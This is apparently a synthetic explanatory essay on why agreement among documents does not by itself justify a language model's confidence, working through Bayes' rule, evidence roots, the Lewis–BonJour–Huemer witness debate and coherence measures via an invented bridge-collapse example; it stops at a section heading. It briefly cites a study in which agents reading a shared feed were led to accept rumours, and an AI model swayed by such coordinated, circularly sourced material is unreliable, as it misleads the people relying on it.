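# Why the internal coherence of a set of documents should not by itself raise a language model's confidence that it is true

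## The question and the concepts it needs

In the theory of knowledge, coherence is the degree to which the statements in a set agree with or support one another. Philosophers have argued for most of a century over whether coherence is a sign of truth. The question now matters in practice because language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, often answer questions using several documents that agree with one another.

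Suppose someone asks a model whether the iron bridge at Kelmsworth, an invented town, fell in a flood in March 1911. The model's training text included nothing about Kelmsworth. (Training is the earlier process that set the model's internal numbers by having it predict enormous amounts of text.) So a search tool fetches five documents from the web, a step called retrieval, and places them in the model's context, the text available to it when it answers. The documents are a local history, a modern engineer's study of the collapse, a museum page, a newspaper's anniversary article and a family memoir. All five give the same night, the same cracked pier and the same fourteen deaths. The history cites the engineer's study, which cites the memoir, which cites the newspaper article, which cites the museum page, which cites the history. How sure should the model be that the bridge fell?

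Coherence is easily confused with consistency, which means only that the documents could all be true together. Consistency is a weak test because unrelated claims can pass it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes that Joan is sitting, that 2+2=4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday. Failing the test does matter, since if the engineer had put the collapse in April, at least one document would be wrong.

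One could instead ask whether the documents support one another. C. I. Lewis, the American philosopher whose 1946 book underlies most of the modern debate, counted a set of reported facts as coherent when each becomes more probable on the assumption that the rest are true. The Kelmsworth documents fit this definition well, since a cracked pier makes a collapse more likely and a collapse makes deaths more likely. But a careful reader could establish all of this just by reading the documents, without finding out whether a bridge fell at Kelmsworth.

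### Reports, contents and Bayes' rule

A report is a single document or statement that asserts a claim, and it is distinct from the claim itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher Erik Olsson writes each item of testimony as a pair ⟨*E*, *A*⟩, where *A* is the content and *E* is the fact that some source reports it. The Kelmsworth file contains five *E*s but, on the main point, only one *A*. On this account, coherence depends only on the *A*s. The reader's evidence is the *E*s, the fact that five documents with this content turned up, and its strength depends on how surprising that would be if no bridge had fallen.

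Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, turns the matter into arithmetic. Its odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out, multiplies the odds before the evidence by a single number to get the odds after it:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\neg A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \neg A)}$$

The vertical bar means "given", and ¬*A* means that *A* is false. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats these ratios as the way evidence distinguishes a hypothesis from its rivals.

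Suppose a reader initially gives the Kelmsworth collapse a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds the newspaper article. The reader thinks there was an 80% chance of finding such an article if the bridge fell and a 20% chance if it did not, since newspapers garble old stories and some web pages are hoaxes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9 and the probability to about 31%. If the article had been equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed, however vivid the article was.

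Now the memoir turns up as well, and the reader rates it exactly as highly as the article. May the reader multiply by 4 again? Only if the two reports are conditionally independent: once the truth of the claim is fixed, one report makes the other neither more nor less likely. In symbols,

$$P(E_2\mid E_1,A)=P(E_2\mid A)\quad\text{and}\quad P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)=P(E_2\mid \neg A).$$

Two honest witnesses to the same flood will tend to agree because they both saw it. The condition allows this but rules out any other reason for them to agree. When it holds, the second multiplication gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, and agreement among mediocre witnesses can make a claim much more probable.

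If the memoirist instead copied the newspaper, the memoir would contain the story whenever the newspaper did, whether or not the story was true. Given the article, the memoir then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 31%.

### Evidence roots

The reader therefore needs to count evidence roots rather than documents. An evidence root is the original observation, author or dataset from which one or more reports descend. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) gives the example of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one version, one analyst has read the audited accounts, another has seen payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three base their different and detailed arguments on the same credit-rating report. Both versions might yield the same vote and the same level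 of confidence, but the first has three roots and the second has one.

A copy is a report that repeats an earlier one, verbatim or paraphrased, and adds no observation of its own. Corroboration is the support a report adds because it descends from a different root. Actual documents often mix the two. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), which builds test transcripts with known ancestry, allows for a report that inherits one root and introduces another, as the memoir would if its author quoted the newspaper and also remembered seeing the wreck. Whether two sources are independent also depends on the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share one measurement for one claim and carry separately gathered evidence for another.

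A second report can still add information when it shares a root with the first. Two historians may read the same parish register, and one may notice an entry that the other missed. Bara states that common ancestry creates dependence, which can fall well short of complete redundancy. The word "evidence" in the name can mislead, because a root need not be reliable. A hoaxer who made up the Kelmsworth flood is also the root of everything that descends from the hoax. Counting roots shows how many separate chances there were for someone to get the facts right, but not whether anyone did.

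To find the roots one needs provenance, the record of where a report came from and through which channel it arrived.

### Two old objections to coherence

Coherentist philosophers held that beliefs are justified by how they fit together, without resting on any foundational beliefs. This is a much stronger claim than that coherence is a useful sign of truth. Two long-standing objections to coherentism also apply, with very little change, to a set of documents.

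The isolation objection starts from the fact that coherence consists only of relations among the members of a set, and those relations would be the same whatever the world was like. The museum page would fit the local history equally well if Kelmsworth had no river. Laurence BonJour, whose 1985 book was a leading defence of coherentism, stated the worry himself. He wrote that, on a coherence theory, a set of beliefs might count as justified while "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe" (quoted in Hauptli 2013, *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*).

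A further objection, the alternative systems objection, is that for any coherent set there are others, equally coherent, that contradict it. BonJour noted that negating every sentence is not enough to produce such a rival, because the negations may not cohere with one another. With documents, it is easier to change one detail throughout. If we replace "1911" with "1913" everywhere in the Kelmsworth file, every citation still resolves and every detail still fits. At most one of the two files has the right year, but they are equally coherent, so coherence cannot be a reason to prefer either.

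Some coherentists accept this consequence. They reply that two people with different and equally self-supporting beliefs may each be justified, given everything else each of them believes. That may be right about whether a person has reasoned responsibly, but it does not help someone find out when, or whether, the bridge fell.

BonJour tried a better answer. He required a justified system to include beliefs that arise spontaneously, as perceptual beliefs do, together with the belief that beliefs of this kind are usually right. This was supposed to ensure that the system received input from the world. He had given up this answer by the time he wrote *Haack on Justification and Experience* (BonJour 1997). He conceded that as long as only the system itself specifies that such input occurs, indefinitely many competing systems can contain the same specification, and "the objection stands." The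 same problem arises with documents. The engineer's study may contain the sentence "I examined the surviving pier in person," but a forged study may contain it too, so that sentence needs checking from outside the set like the rest.

Ludwig Wittgenstein makes the point briefly in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent." He then imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks their memory by picturing the timetable page. This would be a check only if the mental picture could itself be tested for correctness. Otherwise, he writes, it is as if someone bought "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that what it said was true.

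A second copy of the newspaper is decent evidence that the first was not a misprint or a forgery, so it supports the claim that the paper printed the story. It does not make the story more likely to be true. Wittgenstein's shopper has confused the report with its content. This mistake is much harder to notice when the copies are five rewordings of one story under five titles than when they look identical.

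### What a model's confidence can mean

A human reader of the Kelmsworth file can write down 31% as a sincere report of their confidence. A language model's confidence is harder to determine, and researchers have used at least four proxies for it.

The most obvious measure of a model's confidence is the probability it states when asked. To test this measure, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently framed questions to models about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They then inferred one hidden number per case, a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted answers they had held back. It did for the most capable models, and the single stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models did considerably worse.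 *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right.

A model's stated confidence may be informative about something other than whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that it mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

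Other experimenters count how often models accept a claim instead of using self-reports. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) does this with rumours among agents that read a shared feed. Acceptance stayed above 50% both when the agents voted and when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed the case. An acceptance rate is easy to measure but hard to convert into a level of confidence, because a model that gives a claim a 55% probability every time might accept it on every trial.

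One can also measure confidence as persistence, by arguing with the model and seeing whether it holds its position. But measuring confidence can change it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) found that asking models for a confidence score with each answer made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The idea came from human psychology, where repeatedly stating an attitude tends to harden it.

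The last candidate is a signal inside the network. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a model's internal representations can contain usable information about correctness even when its stated confidence contains almost none. It is also unsettled when the model computes its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts the hypothesis that the model computes it only when asked with the hypothesis that the model computes it while answering and stores the result.

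These measures can give different results, so a finding that agreeing documents raise "confidence" should be stated with the measure used. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who hold that attributing a belief to a model should rest on its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and that one verbal report is not enough. A single answer is also noisy. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, roughly half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to generate. All four measures of confidence describe what a model does, and the model goes wrong when this differs from what the evidence warrants under Bayes' rule.

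### The claim

The coherence of a set of reports does not by itself justify more confidence that they are true. Agreement justifies more confidence when the sources are individually credible and sufficiently independent, but a reader cannot establish that the sources meet these conditions from the documents' content alone.

"Credible" here means only that each report, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio above 1, so the source is at least somewhat more likely to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false. "Sufficiently" is needed because independence comes in degrees, and partly dependent reports can still add some evidence. The final clause matters most. Bara proves a version of it, showing that identical sets of reports can call for different conclusions depending on how the reports originated, which the reports themselves do not reveal. For example, five people who each went to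 the Kelmsworth archives could have written exactly the same file as one person who invented all of it.

Hartmann and Trpin, philosophers who propose a new way to measure coherence, value it more highly. They argue that it is probably the best indicator of truth available when there is no more direct evidence. That may well be right for a detective with several witnesses who are known to be separate people and can no longer be questioned. The detective already has independent sources and some evidence of their credibility. A model with five web pages of unknown authorship has neither, but it could often get more direct evidence by finding out who wrote them.

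## What agreement is worth when sources are independent

The modern debate started with a case in C. I. Lewis's 1946 book. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who tell the same detailed story without having conferred. Any one witness's account might be poor evidence, and the story might be improbable to begin with. Lewis argued that their agreement can still make the story highly probable, since "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

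He reasoned that there is one true story and a huge number of false ones. He compared the witnesses' agreement to drawing a marble repeatedly from a very large lot and getting the only white one each time. Similarly, someone who invents a bridge collapse at Kelmsworth has to pick a year, a cause and a death toll. With 50 plausible years, 4 causes and 20 death tolls, there are 4,000 stories to choose from, so two people inventing at random would match about once in 4,000 tries.

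Lewis attached two conditions. The first is that the witnesses must not have colluded. He thought it absurd that unreliable reporters might serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement" (quoted in Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, 2002). The second is that each report must have some credibility of its own, however slight. In a passage quoted in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Lewis wrote that the parts of a novel or a daydream may fit together perfectly without giving anyone the slightest reason to take them as fact.

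BonJour's 1985 book kept the condition that witnesses must not collude but dropped the condition that they must have some initial credibility. Lewis's example, he wrote, shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required." He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if they are known to be habitual liars. BonJour needed this conclusion because coherentists deny that any belief starts out with justification of its own. If he was right, a reader could learn a good deal from five independent web pages that agree, without having a reason to trust any of them.

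### Five independent documents

Take a more sceptical reader of the Kelmsworth file than the one in the previous section. This reader also starts at 10%, but thinks each document had an 80% chance of appearing if the bridge fell and a 40% chance if it did not. Each document then has a likelihood ratio of 2. Assume for now that five authors worked separately, so that the reader may multiply:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 2^5=\frac{32}{9},\qquad P=\frac{32}{32+9}\approx 0.78$$

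| Independent reports | Odds that the bridge fell | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 0.78 |

After reading one of these documents, the reader should still think that the bridge probably stood. Five of them make the collapse more likely than not, and ten would raise its probability to 99%, which supports Lewis's claim.

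The calculation counts only each document's claim that the bridge fell. If the reader also counted the matching night, pier and death toll, each further report would raise the odds by much more than a factor of 2, because, as Lewis argued, people who invent stories separately seldom choose the same details. This is why detailed agreement impresses people. But the exponent in the formula is the number of authors who worked separately, and the 0.78 holds only if the reader is sure there were five. Even a modest chance of a common author lowers it, by an amount calculated in a later section.

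### The proof that worthless reports stay worthless

In 1997, the American philosopher Michael Huemer used the same arithmetic to show that BonJour's claim is false when two witnesses report the same thing. His proof also works for any number of reports.

Let *E*₁ to *E*ₙ be reports that all assert *A*, where *A* is neither certain nor impossible. To have no individual credibility means that hearing any one report leaves the probability of *A* where it was:

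$$P(A\mid E_i)=P(A)$$

If the probability has not moved, the likelihood ratio must be 1, so the report was equally likely either way. Call that likelihood *k*ᵢ:

$$P(E_i\mid A)=P(E_i\mid\neg A)=k_i$$

Conditional independence allows us to multiply these numbers together, both on the assumption that *A* is true and on the assumption that it is false:

$$P(E_1,\dots,E_n\mid A)=k_1k_2\cdots k_n=P(E_1,\dots,E_n\mid\neg A)$$

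The whole set of reports therefore also has a likelihood ratio of 1, and

$$P(A\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)=P(A).$$

Suppose each Kelmsworth document had a 40% chance of appearing whether or not the bridge fell. The chance that all five appear is then 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Their agreement is surprising, but it is equally surprising whether or not the bridge fell, so the reader should stay at 10%. BonJour was right that coincidence is a poor explanation of such agreement, but he overlooked that truth-telling is an equally poor one when what the sources say doesn't depend on the truth.

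When sources have no credibility individually, claims that support each other are no better evidence than claims that repeat each other. Real documents rarely assert exactly the same thing, and James van Cleve, another philosopher in this debate, complained that agreeing witnesses are a drastically oversimplified model of coherence. His example is a set of apparent memories that support one another without repeating one another: a commotion in the night, the smell of a skunk, and a lid that was on the garbage can at bedtime. Olsson had already covered this kind of case. In his example, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. These claims support each other because criminals are more likely to own guns. Olsson proved that if each report depends only on the fact it describes, and neither has any credibility alone, the reports do not change the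 probability that both claims are true.

The same steps show that agreement between conditionally independent reports raises confidence when each report has a likelihood ratio greater than 1. If the ratios are *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the set has the ratio *r*₁*r*₂⋯*r*ₙ, which is larger than any single ratio and grows with each report. Olsson adds that agreement also adds nothing when a source is known to be infallible, because one report from it already settles the matter.

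### Ten suspects

Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* gives an example that shows why many people find this result hard to believe. There are ten equally likely suspects for a crime, one of them called Smith. Twenty witnesses all name Smith. Each is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, and none has spoken to the others. Their agreement seems to show that Smith did it.

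Smith is almost certainly guilty, but each of these witnesses has some credibility individually. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who names the culprit, or a liar, who picks at random among the nine innocent suspects. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 1/2. If he is innocent, only a liar can name him, and the probability is 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, so a single accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%.

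A witness in this case has no credibility only if they are nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. The following table applies the same calculation to witnesses with different levels of honesty.

| Chance that each witness is truthful | Likelihood ratio | Smith's guilt after 1 accusation | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 2.25 | 20% | 56% | 86% |
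| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The row for 20% supports part of what BonJour said about habitual liars. Witnesses who lie four times out of five can still establish Smith's guilt together, because their lies are spread over nine people and their true reports all name Smith. At 10%, their agreement is no longer evidence of his guilt. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, whom Roche quotes, explained why. The chance that three liars would all pick an innocent Smith is only 1 in 729, but with witnesses this dishonest, three truth-tellers are also 729 times less likely than three liars, so the two numbers cancel. Below 10%, each further accusation is evidence that Smith is innocent.

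A reader who knows nothing about five web pages assumes a lot by treating each one as equally likely to be right or wrong, as the table shows. When a question has ten possible answers, a source that is right half the time is very good. Olsson used this point against BonJour, arguing that anyone who expresses ignorance this way has already granted each report some credibility.

The table also assumes that lies are spread evenly. Roche notes that if every witness had a strong private reason to accuse Smith, their agreement would be unsurprising even without collusion. Suppose half the witnesses are honest and the other half would accuse Smith whoever did it. A witness would then name an innocent Smith half the time, instead of 1 time in 18, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 9 to 2. Errors in documents cluster too. Writers who guess at the date of a flood tend to guess a wet month, and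 people who half-remember a disaster tend to attach it to the most famous bridge nearby. Lewis's marbles are a good model of false stories only when no false story is more tempting than the others.

### Replies on BonJour's behalf

Roche thinks that BonJour meant something else by "no credibility." On his reading, a witness has positive credibility if the claim is more than 50% likely once the witness has asserted it, negative credibility if it is less than 50% likely, and none if it is exactly 50% likely. This fits BonJour's description of negative credibility as being "much more likely to be false than true." Each Kelmsworth document then has negative credibility, because the collapse is only 18% likely given one document, but it is 78% likely given all five. On this reading, BonJour's claim is true and does not contradict Lewis's.

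Olsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, calls this definition non-standard and doubts that BonJour held it. Whether or not he did, it is the wrong definition for judging documents, because a report that lowered a claim's probability from 90% to 60% would count as credible despite being evidence against the claim. Adding up evidence depends on whether each report changes the claim's probability, and Roche accepts that agreement between reports has no effect when no single report would have one.

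Huemer himself came to think that his 1997 argument had not refuted coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) he argued that conditional independence asks for too much. Its purpose was to exclude a witness who finds out what another witness will say and repeats it. A weaker condition excludes that as well: if the claim is false, one witness's asserting it does not make the other more likely to assert it. Lewis had defined independence in almost the same way, considering only the case where the claim is false. Huemer showed that the coherentist really needs only this:

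$$P(E_2\mid E_1,A)>P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)$$

The condition is that, once one witness has asserted the claim, the other is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Two reports that meet this condition can be informative together even if neither is informative alone.

In an invented example of such a pair, Ada flips a coin. If it lands heads, she says that the bridge fell; otherwise she says nothing. Ben can see the coin and knows what happened to the bridge. If it fell, he does the same as Ada, and if it stood, he says that it fell only when she says nothing. Each of them says that the bridge fell half the time, whether or not it did, so neither report alone is evidence about the bridge. But if both say it fell, it certainly did, because they never both say so when it stood.

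But if both stay silent, the bridge certainly fell too. Huemer saw that this problem is general. If learning of one report changes nothing, and learning of both raises the probability, then learning that only one was given must lower it, so learning that neither was given must raise it. He assumed that no coherentist would want the shared silence of two witnesses to count in favour of what neither of them said. In the case of Ada and Ben, the information comes from Ben, who knows whether the bridge fell, and the scheme hides his knowledge until someone compares the two reports.

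To avoid the problem, Huemer proposed a different reading of "no credibility." A witness has none, in the new sense, if the witness's assertion changes nothing when the other witness fails to make it:

$$P(A\mid E_1,\neg E_2)=P(A)$$

This captures something real, since a careful reader does discount a dramatic story that appears on one website and nowhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a critic could call the defence incomplete, because Huemer had not shown that agreement must raise the probability under his two new conditions. In fact it must. If *E*₂ is evidence for *A* once *E*₁ is in hand, then finding *E*₂ raises the probability and finding it missing lowers it:

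$$P(A\mid E_1,E_2)>P(A\mid E_1)>P(A\mid E_1,\neg E_2)=P(A)$$

The middle of this chain shows that the first report has individual credibility in the ordinary sense, as Lewis wanted. That report makes the claim more probable before anyone knows whether a second witness will speak.

In the previous section's example, finding the newspaper article multiplied the odds of the collapse by 4, which raised its probability from 10% to 31%. On the same figures, learning that there is no memoir divides the odds by 4 and returns the probability to 10%. The article therefore has no credibility by Huemer's revised definition, even though it raised the probability by itself. Huemer's conditions are consistent, and probability theory does not rule out a coherentism built on them, though he still finds coherentism implausible. But the conditions do not describe a case in which agreement creates evidence from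 sources that had provided none.

### Poston's objection to the framework

Ted Poston, a philosopher at the University of Alabama, thinks the problem lies in how the Bayesian argument represents the witnesses. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, Poston (2021) instead uses ECHO, the philosopher Paul Thagard's model for choosing the set of statements that best explain one another. ECHO scores each way of sorting statements into accepted and rejected. It gives one point for every explanatory link between two accepted statements and one point for every contradictory pair in which one statement is accepted and the other rejected.

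With one witness of unknown reliability, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the testimony equally well, and each scores 2. When two witnesses agree, accepting that both are truthful and independent gives the best sorting, with a score of 12. So testimony has an effect only when a second witness agrees with the first, as BonJour said.

However, the sorting in which both witnesses are misleading and colluding scores 11, only one point lower. The difference comes from one item in Poston's list of evidence, that nobody observed any contact between the witnesses, which their independence explains and collusion does not. Without that item, both sortings score 11. An observation about the witnesses therefore decided the matter, rather than the agreement of their stories, and a reader with only the text of five documents has no such observation.

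Poston also accepts the Bayesian verdict when witnesses report at random. If Tim and Tam each flip a coin to decide whether to report that an event happened, and both coins land heads, their agreement gives no reason to believe that it happened. He objects to treating witnesses the same way when, for all the reader knows, they might be reliable.

Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that agreement can change what each of those witnesses' reports is worth. He once saw an odd shadow in his young son's bedroom and dismissed it. Later his son said something like "snake," and days afterwards his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake." His children often pretended to see animals, so he would have ignored either remark alone. Having heard both, he searched the room and found a snake. Poston thinks the individual reports became evidence only once he noticed that they fitted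 together.

The obvious answer is that each report was already evidence, but too weak to notice. A model of Olsson's, which Poston works through in the same paper, shows how weak it can be. The witnesses are either all perfectly reliable or all guessing at random. If the claim has a prior of 10%, guessers assert it 10% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the witnesses are reliable, then one report raises the claim's probability from 10% to 10.9%. Two agreeing reports raise it to 18%, three to 55% and five to 99%, because agreement makes it more likely that the witnesses are reliable. BonJour's intuition looks like a fair response to numbers of this kind. In this model, a report has no effect at all only if the reader is certain that the witnesses are guessing.

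Poston replies that people do take such things for granted, and may rationally stop. Someone who assumes that a coin is fair should drop the assumption after 723 heads in 1,000 flips, although strict Bayesian updating can never revise a probability of 1. This is a reasonable point about how people reopen settled questions, but if agreement gives a reader reason to stop assuming that the sources are worthless, it gives just as much reason to stop assuming that they are independent. Olsson's model leaves out the possibility that the witnesses are all repeating one invented story, which would make their agreement as likely as perfect reliability would.

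Poston also builds a formal model in which "the evidence is coherent" is a separate statement that the reader can learn. Agreement can raise the probability in this model, but he reports that the same starting conditions also allow agreement to lower it.

*Coherentism*, a chapter that defends a non-Bayesian theory of induction, rejects the whole project of analysing coherence with probability. It argues that coherence is not a probabilistic notion and that philosophers have not yet made it clear enough to formalise. This may be a good objection to measures of coherence, which the next section discusses. It has less force against Huemer's 1997 proof, which uses no definition of coherence, only the probabilities of certain reports if a claim is true and if it is false.

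### Two conditions to check

Both of Lewis's conditions therefore stand, and a reader has to check them before crediting agreement.

A source is individually credible if its likelihood ratio is above 1, even if it is usually wrong. The witness who lies four times in five meets this standard when there are ten suspects, because a random guess would be right only one time in ten. A source that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions may just be guessing. A website that publishes a bridge disaster for every town in the county is not credible, even if it is carefully written, because it would have had a page on Kelmsworth whether or not the disaster happened. If all five documents are like that, the reader's confidence stays at 10%.

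A reader can test for independence by supposing that the claim is false and asking whether one document's asserting it would make the next more likely to assert it too. If it would, the documents are not independent. Huemer contrasts two witnesses who separately assert something with one witness who asserts it twice. The contents are the same in both cases, but with the figures used earlier, five separate authors raise the probability of the Kelmsworth collapse to 78%, while one author who posts the story under five names leaves it at 18%.

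The circular citations in the Kelmsworth file already point to trouble. Deleting them would remove that warning without making the authors any more independent.

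## Why a measure of coherence cannot stand in for that calculation

The calculation in the previous section requires a likelihood ratio for every document, and a reader of five anonymous web pages may have no good way to estimate one. The reader can see what the pages claim, though, so a measure of how well the claims fit together would be useful if a higher score meant a higher probability of truth. Philosophers call such a measure truth-conducive. They have been looking for one since the 1990s and have proposed many measures, but two theorems pose a problem for all of them.

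### Ways to score coherence

The simplest score would be the probability that all the claims are true together, but Olsson shows that this can be the same for two sets of claims that differ in how well they agree. Suppose two witnesses to a robbery both name Steve, while another two name "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James." If there was one robber, the statements in each pair are both true exactly when Steve did it, so the two pairs get the same score, even though the first pair plainly agrees better.

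Olsson and David Glass each put forward a better candidate in 2002, the overlap measure:

$$C_{\text{overlap}}(A,B)=\frac{P(A\wedge B)}{P(A\vee B)}$$

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or." The measure is the share of cases in which both claims are true, out of those in which at least one is. It runs from 0, for claims that cannot both be true, to 1, for claims that are true in exactly the same cases.

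Shogenji had proposed a different measure in 1999:

$$C_{\text{Shogenji}}(A,B)=\frac{P(A\wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The denominator is the probability that both claims would be true if they were unrelated. A score of 1 therefore means that the claims are unrelated, a higher score means that they support each other, and a lower score means that they count against each other.

These measures can rank the same documents in opposite orders. Suppose that the Kelmsworth bridge fell in one of the ten years from 1906 to 1915, and that each year is equally likely.

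| What the two documents say | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "1910, 1911 or 1912" | 1 | 3.3 |
| One says "1911," the other "1911 or 1912" | 0.5 | 5 |

The overlap measure favours the documents that say exactly the same thing, however vague, while Shogenji's measure favours the documents that converge on something specific. Olsson suggested that the overlap measure tracks how far the claims agree and Shogenji's tracks how striking the agreement is. That seems right, and neither property is obviously the true meaning of "coherence."

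The gap widens with more documents. If *n* documents all assert a claim *A*, the overlap is 1 whatever *n* is, while Shogenji's score is 1/*P*(*A*)ⁿ⁻¹. The Kelmsworth collapse has a prior of 10%, so Shogenji's score is 10 for two documents and 10,000 for five, even if one person posted all five under different names.

Branden Fitelson's measure, from 2003, is more elaborate. It takes every way of choosing two groups of claims from the set, with no claim in both groups, and asks how strongly one group *S* supports the other group *T*:

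$$\frac{P(T\mid S)-P(T\mid \neg S)}{P(T\mid S)+P(T\mid \neg S)}$$

Each comparison gives a number between −1 and 1, and the coherence of the set is the average of these numbers. Five claims require 180 comparisons and ten require about 57,000, which is partly why Olsson has objected to the measure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several more measures and no consensus on which is best. In a 2017 psychological study, two of the newer ones matched people's intuitive judgments of coherence better than other established measures did. Computer scientists have borrowed the measures to judge whether the keywords a program extracts from a text make sense together. The measures suit this task because the aim is to match human judgment, and nobody has to decide whether a keyword is true.

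### Whether added detail helps

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that no measure of coherence could be a guide to truth. You can often make a set of claims more coherent by adding a claim that explains the others. But the new claim could itself be false, so unless the old claims already imply it, adding it lowers the probability that the whole set is true.

Their own example, which Olsson summarises, was a detective story. A detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The detective's beliefs are now much more coherent, but they are jointly less probable than before because they also include the claim that Dunnit has a twin.

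The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a simpler case. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit badly, since most birds fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, and the three claims fit together well, since penguins are birds that cannot fly.

We can put numbers on this with an invented zoo of 1,000 animals. It has 400 birds, of which 380 can fly, 10 are penguins and 10 are other flightless birds. None of the remaining 600 animals can fly. If Tweety is an animal picked at random, "bird" and "cannot fly" are both true with a probability of 2%, and their Shogenji score is 0.08. With "penguin" added, the score rises to 4.0 and the joint probability falls to 1%. (The overlap measure drops from 0.02 to 0.01, because adding a claim can never raise it. Critics of the measure regard this as a defect.)

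The arithmetic is correct, but it answers the wrong question. It gives the probability of the claims before anyone has made them, and the reader has heard Jane, Carl and Rick. Luc Bovens and Olsson pointed this out in 2002, appealing to the principle that one should use all the evidence one has. The comparison that matters is between

$$P(A_1,A_2\mid E_1,E_2)\quad\text{and}\quad P(A_1,A_2,A_3\mid E_1,E_2,E_3),$$

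where the *A*s are the claims and the *E*s are the reports of them. Rick's statement adds a claim that could be false, but it is also new evidence, and it bears on what Jane and Carl said. Bovens and Olsson showed that a larger and more coherent set can come out more probable than the smaller set it extends.

### The probability that every report is true

To see when this happens, we need the probability that all the claims are true given that all the reports have arrived. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) gives a formula for this probability, assuming that the sources are equally good and conditionally independent, so that each report depends only on whether its own claim is true. Each source makes its report with probability *p* if the claim is true and with a lower probability *q* if it is false.

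Suppose that exactly *i* of the *n* claims are false. The true claims then produce their reports with probability *p* each and the false ones with probability *q* each, so the chance of getting all *n* reports is

$$p^{\,n-i}q^{\,i}.$$

Let *a*ᵢ be the prior probability that exactly *i* claims are false. Adding up all the ways in which the full set of reports could have arrived gives

$$P(E_1,\dots,E_n)=\sum_{i=0}^{n}a_i\,p^{\,n-i}q^{\,i}.$$

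Only the term with *i* = 0, which is *a*₀*p*ⁿ, belongs to the case where every claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that case is its share of the total. Dividing top and bottom by *p*ⁿ and writing *x* for *q*/*p* leaves

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)=\frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}a_i\,x^{i}}.$$

*x* is the reciprocal of the previous section's likelihood ratio, so a report with a likelihood ratio of 10 has an *x* of 0.1. The five Kelmsworth documents are a special case because they all make the same claim. Either none of the claims is false or all five are, and *a*₀ is 0.1 and *a*₅ is 0.9. When *x* is 0.5, the formula gives 78%, as before.

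In the zoo example, if each report about Tweety has a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability that Jane and Carl are both right is 17%. After Rick's report, the probability that all three are right is 48%, so Klein and Warfield's conclusion fails here. But if the likelihood ratio is only 2, the probability is about 4% both with and without Rick's report. How much a coherent addition helps therefore depends on how good the sources are, which the coherence score was supposed to let the reader ignore.

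### Two files that change places

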